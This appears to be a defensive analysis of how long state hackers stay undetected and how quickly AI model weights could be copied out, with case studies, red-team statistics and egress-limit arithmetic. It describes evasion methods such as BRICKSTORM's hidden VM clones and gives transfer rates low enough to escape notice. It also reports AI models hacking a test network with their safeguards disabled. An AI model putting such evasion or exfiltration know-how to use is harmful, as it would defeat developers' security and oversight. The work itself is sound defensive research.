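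Washington State publishes the underlying data as *Data Breach Notifications Affecting Washington Residents*. A copy on the data website Baselight has 1,285 rows, with columns for when each breach began and ended, when the organisation became aware of it, and how many days it took to identify and contain. Another column records whether the organisation discovered the breach while it was still in progress, which cannot be worked out from a median dwell time.

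The Washington State Attorney General's Office counts the days from "the start of the breach" until the affected organisation discovers it. This is close to dwell time but not identical, because state law defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of data. Some organisations may therefore count from the day the intruder took the data, even if the intruder had already been in the network for months.

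The notices also have their own selection effect. Ransomware caused 41% of them but made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, so a median based on the notices would depend even more on how soon criminals choose to reveal themselves. Another 22% of the notices involved events such as a stolen laptop or a letter sent to the wrong person rather than cyberattacks, and anyone studying intruders would have to remove them.

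Washington State requires organisations to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, often before investigators have finished. The state's Attorney General's Office warns that notices are often incomplete, that new facts can emerge months later, and that its statistics are estimates. It raised its count of residents affected in 2023 from 4.06 million to 4.52 million after first publishing it. Start dates may need similar corrections, especially for long intrusions, where investigators may take months to find the earliest trace.

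The biggest gap is that the law covers only personal information, such as Social Security numbers, medical records and passwords for online accounts. It does not cover model weights. If a state intruder copied an AI developer's weights without taking any personal information, this law would not require the developer to tell the attorney general, even if the developer discovered the theft the same day. The absence of such a theft from the state's data is therefore not evidence that none has happened.

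## How long have known state intruders gone undetected?

The median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, nearly nine times the median for its whole caseload. Individual cases vary widely. The US State Department noticed a Chinese group reading its email after about a month, while another Chinese group stayed in one network for more than three years.

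The 122-day figure is rough. If there were about 66 espionage cases, as estimated earlier, and σ = 2, its 95% confidence interval runs from just over two months to just over seven.

The identical median that Kutscher reports for North Korean IT workers is presumably a coincidence, because they go unnoticed for different reasons.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers get into companies by applying for jobs, whereas spies usually have to break in. Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026) describes how these workers use false identities to pass interviews and then work through "laptop farms", where a local accomplice looks after the employers' laptops so that the workers can control them from abroad. Some of them are among their employer's best performers. A suspected North Korean also applied for a job at Nisos, which investigates employment fraud.

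Security software mostly looks for things an ordinary employee wouldn't do, such as running malware or logging in to an unfamiliar server, so it has little to detect when an IT worker simply does the job. The better clues concern the person's identity: a face that doesn't match the documents, a laptop sent to an odd address, or remote-control software on that laptop. Recruiters and managers see some of these clues but may never mention them to the security team.

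Kutscher reports that several of these workers stayed for more than a year. Their long stays also mean something different from a spy's, because they are mainly there to earn a salary. An engineer hired under a false name could have access to the employer's secrets from the first week, while a spy may spend months searching for them.

This median also comes from a small sample. Insiders were behind 6% of the 2025 cases in which Mandiant could identify the method of entry, which is at most about 25 of its 412 cases. Most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers. Some employers find out much sooner. The security company LevelBlue describes detecting a North Korea-linked remote worker in an episode that ran from 15 to 25 August 2025.

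### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. A backdoor is a program that lets an intruder return to a machine and run commands on it. One or more closely related Chinese groups use BRICKSTORM for espionage. Mandiant had been responding to these intrusions since March 2025, mostly at law firms, technology companies and providers of online software or outsourced services.

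CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* counts dozens of affected US organisations, excluding their customers. Google and CrowdStrike both trace the campaign to at least 2022.

The intruders installed BRICKSTORM on appliances (devices sold with built-in software) that could not run EDR. CyberScoop's *Brickstorm malware powering ‘next-level’ Chinese cyberespionage campaign* lists email security gateways and vulnerability scanners as examples. The intruders also consistently targeted servers running VMware, software that lets one physical machine host many virtual ones. They typically worked from one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve.

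The intruders logged in to ordinary computers from these appliances with valid passwords. EDR on those computers could record the login, but it would look like a real account connecting from one of the company's own devices. Yoder and colleagues advise defenders to treat such connections as suspicious anyway, because an appliance rarely needs to log in to a Windows machine.

The intruders even copied servers that did have EDR. In at least two cases, they used VMware's management server to clone important machines, such as the directory server that holds everyone's passwords. They never switched the clones on, so the security software on them never started, and the intruders could read the files directly from the virtual disks. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the clone was ready in under five minutes and the intruder deleted it within half an hour.

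Lists of known malware were little help either. Mandiant never saw the group use the same file or internet domain against two victims.

Yoder and colleagues do not explain what first exposed the campaign. CyberScoop dates the first detections to the summer of 2025, but Mandiant was already responding in March, and the Belgian security company NVISO described BRICKSTORM attacks on European businesses that spring. Some victims found the malware by searching their backups with YARA, a tool that can detect patterns typical of a malware family without an exact match. In several cases the intruders had already deleted BRICKSTORM from the live system, so it remained only in the backup.

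Google published a free scanner in September 2025, and Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, predicted that many organisations would use it to find current or past intrusions. Those victims could reasonably be counted as having detected the intrusions internally, although they probably would not have looked without Google's warning. The growing share of internal detections in Mandiant's figures may therefore partly reflect better public warnings.

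### How unusual is an average of 393 days?

BRICKSTORM's average dwell time of 393 days is a mean, but dwell times are usually reported as medians. This weakens CyberScoop's contrast between that average and the days or weeks of a more typical intrusion. The BRICKSTORM mean is 3.2 times Mandiant's median for espionage. In Sophos' yearly data, the mean was also about three times the median, so the BRICKSTORM intrusions could have the same median as other espionage.

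The average may also come from very few cases. BRICKSTORM appeared in 1.2% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, or five of 412. If those five produced the average, they lasted 1,965 days in total. If one of them lasted three years, the other four would have averaged about seven months.

Missing logs, however, may make reported dwell times shorter than the true ones. Kutscher notes that even a victim who kept logs for 360 days could not have reconstructed the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. EDR products usually keep detailed records for only 7 to 30 days, though they often keep alerts for six months or more.

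### Two BRICKSTORM victims

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber centre, gives dates for one intrusion. On 11 April 2024, Chinese state hackers used a web shell, a hidden page that accepts commands, on the victim's web server. The same day, they moved to a directory server and copied its password database.

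On 12 April, the intruders reached a second directory server, deeper in the network, and later copied its database too. From it they got an account belonging to the company that managed the victim's IT, which they used to get into the VMware management server and install BRICKSTORM. They also stole cryptographic keys from a server that handles logins. They still had access on 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first known activity.

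The intruders copied the first password database on the first known day of the intrusion, so detection after 122 days, or even after one week, would have come too late to prevent its loss. Earlier detection would still have limited what they could do with the passwords. The intrusion may have begun before that day, since CISA could not establish when somebody had planted the web shell.

The second case became public in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Volexity discovered it in September 2025 and concluded that the intruders had been inside for at least 18 months. They had put BRICKSTORM on a file storage appliance and used it with stolen credentials to get into the victim's Microsoft 365 accounts, where their activity blended in with normal traffic. VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* reports that unusual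 network traffic from the appliance prompted the investigation.

Volexity then found BRICKSTORM on the firewall of the company that managed the victim's IT, and believes the intruders got in through it. If so, even perfect monitoring of the victim's own computers could have missed the start of the attack.

In February 2026, Google reported that suspected Chinese hackers had been exploiting an unknown flaw in Dell's RecoverPoint software since mid-2024. That was about a year and a half before the public, or most of Dell's customers, could have known to look.

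### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon: outsiders gave the warning

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing networks. According to the company's timeline, Russian state hackers were inside its systems by 4 September 2019, and the company later found signs of activity from January 2019. In February 2020 the hackers built a backdoor into Orion, and from late March customers installed it with a routine update. The hackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, 15 months after the first access in its timeline.

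The warning came from a customer, the security company FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time. Its security staff had noticed that an employee's account had two phones registered for logging in, and when they asked the employee about the second phone, he or she knew nothing about it. In GBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, recalls recognising early on that the intruders were professionals because of the care they took to hide.

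By then, the intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used for testing its clients' defences. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims.

Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic in May 2020 from a server running a trial copy of Orion. The department brought in Mandiant, but nobody realised that the software itself contained a backdoor. Whether the department detected the intrusion in May or in December depends on how detection is defined, as in the earlier example of an analyst who deletes some malware and closes the ticket.

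In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that breaks into power, water and transport systems, had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt those systems in a conflict.

One victim, a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of the intrusion in November 2023 when the FBI called. The security company Dragos later estimated that it had lasted more than 300 days. The intruders had taken data on the utility's operating procedures and grid layout.

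### Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard: victims found them

In May 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at about two dozen organisations. It had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which allowed it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department noticed in mid-June because its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used a log that Microsoft then supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the group had by then downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails.

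The one-month dwell time, which is short for espionage, covers only the mailboxes. The stolen key, which dated from 2016, was more valuable than the mail. When the board published its report in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained it. The company apparently did not notice the loss of one of its most sensitive secrets until the group used the key against a customer with good logs.

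Microsoft itself detected an intrusion by the Russian group Midnight Blizzard on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. The group started guessing passwords in late November and got into an old test account that did not require a second login step. From there, it reached the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, and copied messages and attachments. Microsoft's investigators traced the activity through mailbox logs.

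### F5 and Salt Typhoon

F5, which makes equipment that directs and protects internet traffic, told investors in October 2025 that it had learned on 9 August of a state intruder with long-term access to its systems. The intruder had taken some of the source code for its main product and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. Bloomberg reported that the intrusion began in late 2023 and that F5 had given customers a guide to hunting for BRICKSTORM. F5 has not publicly explained how it learned of the intruder.

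Salt Typhoon is the Chinese group best known for breaking into US telephone companies, where it obtained call records and some officials' communications. Cisco, which makes many of the routers it attacked, reported that the group had stayed in one victim's network for more than three years. Kutscher describes a group that largely matches Salt Typhoon and has probably been active since 2020. It is one of the groups mentioned earlier that capture passwords from traffic on edge devices.

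Kutscher reports multi-year intrusions in two other espionage campaigns. In one, a suspected Iranian group targeted aerospace and defence companies, sometimes getting in through virtual desktops that the victim had set up for a supplier. In the other, the intruders hid traces of their activity and deleted their malware once it was running, which left it only in the memory of servers that were rarely restarted.

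### Intruders caught within days

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, took nine days to detect an intruder it believed was working for a government. The intruder got in on 14 November 2023 with credentials stolen in an earlier breach of a supplier. On 23 November, the intruder gave administrator rights to an account, and an automatic alert reached the security team within minutes. The team cut off the intruder's access by the next day.

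Cloudflare had limited the damage, since the intruder never reached its main network or customer data. But the intruder had already archived 76 source code repositories. Cloudflare could not establish whether the code had left its network, so it treated the repositories as stolen.

T-Mobile seems to have done better. In November 2024, it announced that it had spotted intruders coming in from a connected phone company's network. It cut the connection and said the intruders had not reached customers' calls, messages or other sensitive data. They behaved like Salt Typhoon, but T-Mobile could not be certain who they were.

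### Who noticed, and what had gone

This table leaves out T-Mobile, which did not publish a start date. It includes one victim each for Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

| Victim | First known access | Detection | Time undetected | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 months | A customer |
| Littleton utility (Volt Typhoon) | Early 2023 | November 2023 | More than 300 days | FBI |
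| State Department (Storm-0558) | May 2023 | June 2023 | About 1 month | Own staff |
| Cloudflare | 14 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 | 9 days | Own staff |
| Microsoft (Midnight Blizzard) | Late November 2023 | January 2024 | About 7 weeks | Own staff |
| F5 | Late 2023 | August 2025 | About 20 months | Not public |
| Volexity's client | March 2024 or earlier | September 2025 | At least 18 months | Unclear |
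| CISA's BRICKSTORM case | April 2024 or earlier | Unclear | About 17 months or more | Unclear |
| Cisco's case (Salt Typhoon) | Not public | Not public | More than 3 years | Not public |

Outsiders gave the first warning in two of the five cases where the discoverer is known. Those two intrusions lasted 10 and 15 months, while the three that victims discovered on their own lasted between nine days and seven weeks. Intrusions first reported by outsiders also lasted longer in Mandiant's wider caseload, partly because outsiders are left to find the ones that victims haven't already caught.

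Small signs gave the intruders away: a second phone, a change to an account's rights, an unusual pattern of mailbox access, and strange traffic from a storage appliance. In each case the intruder had behaved oddly, and no security product had recognised known malware. Luck played some part, since FireEye's staff could easily have assumed that their colleague had bought a new phone, and the State Department would have had much less evidence without the more expensive logs.

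An intruder who attacks many organisations is more likely to be noticed by at least one of them. Suppose each of 22 victims independently has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder within a month. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²², or 68%, and that victim can then warn the others. An intruder who attacks a single organisation has only a 5% chance of being noticed. The BRICKSTORM group used different files and domains for each victim, which made one victim's discovery less useful to the others. An AI developer cannot count on a warning from another company if a state intruder has prepared an operation for its network alone.

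In nearly every case where the victim has disclosed what happened, the intruders stole data, or probably did, before they were detected. Cloudflare had to assume that it had lost source code within nine days of the break-in, and the victim in CISA's case lost passwords on the first day. In BRICKSTORM cases, intruders logged in to victims' internal code repositories with valid credentials and downloaded whole collections as ZIP files, as a developer might. Only T-Mobile said that it had stopped the intruders before they reached anything sensitive.

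Defenders probably do better than the famous cases suggest, because an intrusion they stop before any theft rarely makes the news, and the victim often has no duty to disclose it. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations in 2025. That figure covers criminals as well as spies, and missing logs make it too low, but it suggests that intruders succeed less often than they do in the famous cases.

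The famous cases also seem unusually long. Their median in the table is 15 months, almost four times Mandiant's median for espionage. Security companies write about long intrusions because they are alarming and technically interesting, while an intrusion caught on the second day usually appears only in an internal report.

Both sets leave out undetected intrusions, which biases both medians the other way. After the BRICKSTORM disclosures, CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters it was logical to assume there were more victims officials had not yet reached. The table therefore cannot show how often state intruders get caught, or whether a typical one stays for four months, 15 months or several years.

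### Intruders who stayed after detection

Dwell time is measured only until detection, but the intruder may remain after that. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed a new copy of the malware on a VMware server after the victim had begun investigating. They set it to stay inactive until a date months later, when the investigators would probably have gone. Yoder and colleagues take this as evidence that the intruders were watching the response.

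Midnight Blizzard also kept going after Microsoft detected it in January 2024. In March, Microsoft announced that the group was using information from the stolen emails to try to get further into the company's systems, and had reached some of Microsoft's source code.

After Volexity's client removed the intruders, they came back. They used stolen administrator credentials to log in to the firewall, gave themselves VPN access and put two more pieces of malware on another storage device. One was a simple program that Volexity thinks was a backup in case the client found the other.

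## What do tests with a known start time show?

Staged intrusions avoid the missing cases and uncertain dates of incident response data. A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation, usually with its permission, to measure its defences. The testers record when they got in, and the results include intrusions that nobody noticed. In one test, a team imitating a state intruder spent five months in a US federal agency's network before telling the agency's security staff it was there.

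Suppose a company stages five intrusions that each last up to 150 days. Its defenders detect three, after 2, 9 and 40 days, and miss the other two. An incident response firm would hear only of the three detected intrusions, which have a median of 9 days, while the median for all five is 40 days. Calculating that median requires knowing only that the two missed intrusions went undetected for more than 40 days. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. Unlike right-truncated cases, they stay in the data, with a known minimum time to detection.

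Testers also log what they do after getting in, so a company can measure detection latency from any logged action, such as reaching the model weights.

### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA can test US federal agencies without warning, and in 2023 it did so at a large civilian agency it does not name. A few "trusted agents" there were in contact with the testers, but the security team did not know about the test.

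CISA reports that its team broke in twice. The team first exploited a known flaw in a web server, which gave it control of a group of servers but no way into the agency's Windows network. It then sent phishing emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one employee opened the malicious file. On a file share, the team found a list of passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two of the listed accounts had powerful administrator rights and passwords more than eight years old. Using these accounts, the team eventually took over the whole Windows network and then entered a partner organisation's.

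Once the testers had met their main goals, they tried to attract attention by using a wider range of tools and methods, including those of less skilled intruders. A security team that spots something suspicious during a test normally asks the testers whether they caused it. After five months nobody had asked, so CISA told the security team about the intrusion. The agency would therefore have taken at least five months to detect it.

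The agency's EDR products caught several of the testers' tools, including the original phishing file, but the security staff did not always review EDR alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the servers without telling the security team. The testers could see this and reinstalled their software under a different name and connected it to a different address. If the first alert counted as detection, the dwell time in the Windows network might have been close to zero.

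The agency's tools also failed to flag 8 GB of traffic that a bug in one of the testers' programs sent through the network in a single afternoon. This shows that defenders can overlook a continuous flow lasting hours. It doesn't show that the agency would have missed a theft of model weights, because weights can be more than a hundred times that size.

The test also confirms that investigators can easily misdate an intrusion. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, but the testers had been inside for five months. The testers had also changed the dates on their files, and the agency's analysts trusted those dates and misjudged the timeline. An incident response firm could find out how often its investigators make such mistakes by having them date a red team's arrival without telling them the real date.

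This was only one agency, and an AI developer may have fewer forgotten passwords and read its alerts more carefully. But CISA's team also succeeded at an operator of critical infrastructure that had asked for a test, which suggests that its managers took security seriously. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that the team compromised one of the servers that control accounts in the network, and a dashboard for industrial equipment.

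### When defenders know a test is coming

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests companies that monitor their customers' networks. MITRE (2024) announced an evaluation of 11 such companies, in which its testers imitated menuPass, a Chinese espionage group, and a criminal who used the ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware. Palo Alto Networks, which took part, describes a five-day test in which the companies were not allowed to block the attack or clean up after it. The attack therefore continued even after they had spotted it. According to Sophos, MITRE waited until the end to reveal which groups it was imitating.

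MITRE measured each company's mean time to detect, and the companies used the results in their advertising. Bitdefender claimed one of the lowest times. SentinelOne called its time "optimal" and reported that it had detected all 14 major steps of the attacks.

A low mean detection time is only impressive if the company missed few steps, because the mean leaves out missed steps. If one company reports seven of the 14 steps after ten minutes each and misses the rest, its mean is ten minutes. A second company that reports the same seven just as quickly and the other seven after an hour has done better, but its mean is 35 minutes.

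The evaluation shows whether skilled analysts can recognise an attack when they know that one will come within five days. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary week, when they have no particular reason to expect one. Five days is also too short to test whether they would notice a patient intruder.

The Pentagon runs longer and more varied tests, but publishes little about how often its defenders detect the attackers. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, covers more than 70 cyber assessments in the year to September 2025. It gives no detection rate, but reports that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. The results for individual military commands are classified.

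Better defence may explain this, but weak red teams may too. The same report calls for more resources for them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, on the 2019 fiscal year, had already described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and state attackers. Three years later, DOT&E wrote that shortages of staff and resources still limited how well it could test defences against teams imitating such attackers. A network that has become harder for an overstretched red team to enter may be no harder for a Chinese intelligence agency to enter.

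DOT&E also found that Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team attacks, which it considers an improvement. It credits a team of defenders embedded with the ships and the planned responses they hand out before each assessment. The crews have evidently learned to report what they see. But the defenders would not have time to hand out instructions before a state intruder attacked, so the reporting rate is probably higher in these tests than it would be in a real attack.

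### How quickly testers reach their goals

Mandiant's red teams needed five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, according to Kutscher's post on the firm's 2023 data. The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations that year was 10 days. Under the log-normal model used earlier (σ = 2), victims would have learned of about 36% of those intrusions within five days and 43% within seven. An intruder as fast as an average Mandiant red team would therefore have achieved its objectives before most of these victims knew of the intrusion.

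This comparison is limited because Kutscher gives neither the number of tests nor the share in which defenders caught the testers. If the average covers only the teams that succeeded, it leaves out every test that defenders stopped. Objectives also vary by client, and copying several terabytes of model weights could take longer than achieving a typical objective.

AI models have recently completed simulated attacks in hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the institute's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

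Two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure problem stopping its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and that a setup error had given the model a head start.

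No security team was watching the network, so the result is evidence of how fast a model can attack, not of whether defenders would detect it. In an earlier report, AISI noted that its simulated networks also lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. If Zero Energy had no such penalties, nothing discouraged the models from setting off alerts, and an attack that had to avoid detection might take much longer than five hours. Unit 42's AI-assisted simulation, which reached exfiltration in 25 minutes, is also evidence only of speed.

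### How many tests does a detection rate need?

A security team that detects ten red team attacks out of ten may still miss many real ones. If it misses a share *m* of all attacks, and the tests are independent, its chance of detecting *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, it would detect all ten attacks about a third of the time.

Statisticians usually ask how high the miss rate could be before a perfect score became a surprise, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. That limit satisfies

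(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten tests the limit is 26%, and for 30 it is about 10%. A single miss raises it considerably.

| Number of tests | Highest plausible miss rate if the team detects all of them | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

Few organisations could run enough full-length tests to reach the bottom row of this table. CISA's test took about eight months, including three in which the testers worked with the defenders, so 299 such tests in a row would take about 200 years. In a few weeks, a company could run 299 short automated tests of a single action, such as copying a large file to an outside server, but it would learn only how well it detects that action.

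The limits in the table also assume that the tests are independent, which is often untrue. SentinelOne detected all 14 steps, which would give a limit of 19% if the steps were independent. But the steps belonged to only two simulated intruders, and an analyst who has spotted an intruder's first step will be looking out for the next. Counting intruders instead of steps, two out of two gives a limit of 78%.

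Repeating a familiar attack causes the same problem. CISA found that defenders at the agency it tested were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular techniques, and that a new team using different ones avoided nearly all detection. When the defenders wrote detection rules for one of the CISA team's tools, they found several similar files but none of the six other systems the team used to control its malware. If a company's testers use the same three sets of techniques ten times each, detecting all 30 attacks may show little more about a new intruder than detecting three out of three. The upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate would then be 63% rather than 10%.

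A company that wants to protect model weights should also count a test as a miss if the defenders noticed the red team only after the simulated theft. If they detect all ten attacks in a series of tests, but four of them too late, the miss rate is four in ten.

The same arithmetic limits what a failed test can show. An agency that detects 95% of such intrusions would still miss one in 20, so even an agency that good could have missed CISA's single test. CISA's findings that alerts went unread and that an investigation never reached the security team are better evidence than the test result, because those failures would have helped other intruders too.

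### Are red teams a fair substitute for state intruders?

Red teams usually have less time than state intruders, and they work under rules. A tester with two weeks cannot spend a year watching how administrators behave, and may have to take more conspicuous steps to finish on schedule. Testers may also lack the secret software flaws that a state can buy or discover. These limits make testers easier to catch, so a high detection rate in tests probably overstates how well the same defenders would do against a state.

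But a failure to detect the red team is more convincing, because defenders who miss it are unlikely to detect a more careful team. CISA's team got in through a flaw that was already public, deleted no logs, and was trying to get caught for part of the test.

Some of a red team's advantages could have the opposite effect, making the defenders look slower than they would be against an outsider. A company's own testers may already know where the weights are and who can reach them, while a foreign spy would have to find out and might give themselves away doing so. A company can reduce this bias by hiring outside testers and telling them no more than a spy would know.

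Longer tests partly address the objection about time. DOT&E's latest report lists six long-running campaigns in which red teams used their access to one command's networks to prepare attacks on others. These campaigns resemble a state group's work more closely than an attack confined to a single exercise does. Tests still can't be fully realistic, because they must not do serious harm. In an earlier report, DOT&E complained that the people in charge of exercises seldom let crews experience the effects of a realistic attack, which gave them "a false sense of confidence". This matters less for espionage, since spies try to avoid visible effects.

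Defenders who know about a test will also look better than they are. An organisation can avoid this by keeping the test secret from its security team, as CISA did, though somebody has to know about it in case the testers break something. If secret tests are frequent, analysts may start to assume that anything odd is the red team again. They need a quick way to check with someone who knows, and the answer must not reveal tests that they haven't yet noticed.

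Published test results are a selection too. Testers record failures as well as successes, but a test's owner can still decide not to publish the results. Security companies have good reason to advertise evaluations they did well in, and CISA has good reason to publish tests that teach a lesson, while the Pentagon keeps many of its results secret. Averaging the public tests therefore doesn't give a reliable detection rate. If an AI developer wanted outsiders to believe its own rate, it would have to announce the number of planned tests before starting the first, and then report every result.

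## How long does it take to copy model weights out of a network?

Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, and about 93 days over one that carries 1 megabit per second. At the slower speed, the theft of a large model could last longer than most of the intrusions Mandiant investigates. A developer can limit how fast data leaves its network, but it can't control how careful the intruder is.

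### How large the files are

The size of a weights file depends on how many numbers, or parameters, the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but the sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the Chinese company's newest model, the same number as Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The models in its *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection had 1 trillion. The formula gives these file sizes at three common levels of precision.

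| Model | Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The real files come close to this. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), and the download is 1.56 TB, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, presumably because the format adds scaling factors and Moonshot AI kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

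Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. A thief would still need all 2.8 trillion, because the model uses different parameters for different tokens.

A developer may keep the same model at several levels of precision, such as one version for further training and a smaller one for answering customers. An estimate of how long a theft would take should be based on the smallest version in the network that performs well.

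### From file size to transfer time

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes of eight bits each, so the transfer time in seconds is eight times the file size in bytes, divided by the network speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes 8,000 seconds to transfer at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second.

| Speed | 1 TB | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3 as published) | 5.6 TB (Kimi K3 at 16 bits) |
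|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 hours | 5 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 days | 52 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days | 17 months |

These times assume that the thief sends data at full speed around the clock, so any interruption makes the theft take longer. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shorten the transfer considerably.

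In the earlier fictional intrusion, the copying took six hours. Moving one terabyte in that time requires about 370 megabits per second, which is a lot for one engineer's laptop but very little for a data centre.

If we know how long the thief can stay in the network, the same calculation gives the slowest speed at which they can still finish copying the weights.

| Time available | Speed needed for 1 TB | Data per day |
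|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Mandiant's overall median for 2025) | 6.6 megabits per second | 71 GB |
| 122 days (its median for espionage) | 0.76 megabits per second | 8.2 GB |
| 393 days (the BRICKSTORM average) | 0.24 megabits per second | 2.5 GB |

The first of these speeds is roughly what it takes to stream one high-definition film, and the other two are far lower. A thief with 122 days would need to send about 8 GB a day, the amount that went unflagged in one afternoon of CISA's test.

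The table's speeds also apply only if copying starts on the day of the break-in. In the fictional case it started after three days and 13 hours. If the thief had 14 days in all, that delay would raise the necessary speed from 6.6 to 8.8 megabits per second. With 122 days, it would make almost no difference. Making the weights hard to find is therefore a real obstacle to a thief in a hurry, but not much of one to a thief who can stay for months, unless defenders detect the search.

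### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it over the network, whatever method they used. The paper draws on work from 2024 that proposed using egress limits against weight theft. The servers that run a language model mostly send out text, which takes up far less space than the weights. A developer could therefore cap the servers' uploads at roughly what customers need, and an intruder who controlled every server would still need a long time to get the weights out.

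The minimum time depends on the number of customers. Suppose the average customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A model with a million customers then sends out 30 GB a day. If the developer caps outgoing data at exactly that amount, copying the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take 52 days if the thief used the whole allowance and no customer received an answer, and longer otherwise. With 100 million customers, the cap would have to be 3 TB a day, and the minimum would fall to about half a day. Sending customers images, audio and video as well would require a higher cap and shorten the minimum further.

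Egress limits are therefore most useful for a model that few people use, such as one not yet released. Suppose 1,000 researchers work with such a model and each receives 100 times as much text as an ordinary customer. Together they need only 3 GB a day. If egress were capped at that amount, stealing 1.56 TB would take at least 520 days.

Developers can tighten the limit by compressing the model's answers before they leave the data centre. Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size. In the example with a million customers, that would cut the daily traffic from 30 GB to less than 3 GB and raise the minimum time needed to steal the weights from 52 days to about 19 months.

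They also tested a much stricter limit, in which a large model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from a smaller model. The smaller model then writes the full response outside the protected area. On harder tests, this corrected between 7% and 38% of the problems that the smaller model had got wrong and a larger one had got right. But much of that gain came from the smaller model checking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it corrected 7.9% with the large model's answers and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. The large model also had the correct solution to refer to, which it would not have in practice. A limit this strict would therefore protect the weights extremely well, but customers would lose most of the large model's advantage over the smaller one.

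#### Anthropic's limits

The AI developer Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new security measures. It does not state the limit.

Anthropic expected to lower its limits on outbound data over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had otherwise compromised its systems. The limits slow the theft, but somebody still has to detect it. They also make detection easier, because a transfer that uses an unusual share of a small allowance stands out. Anthropic reported that setting limits required its staff to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions.

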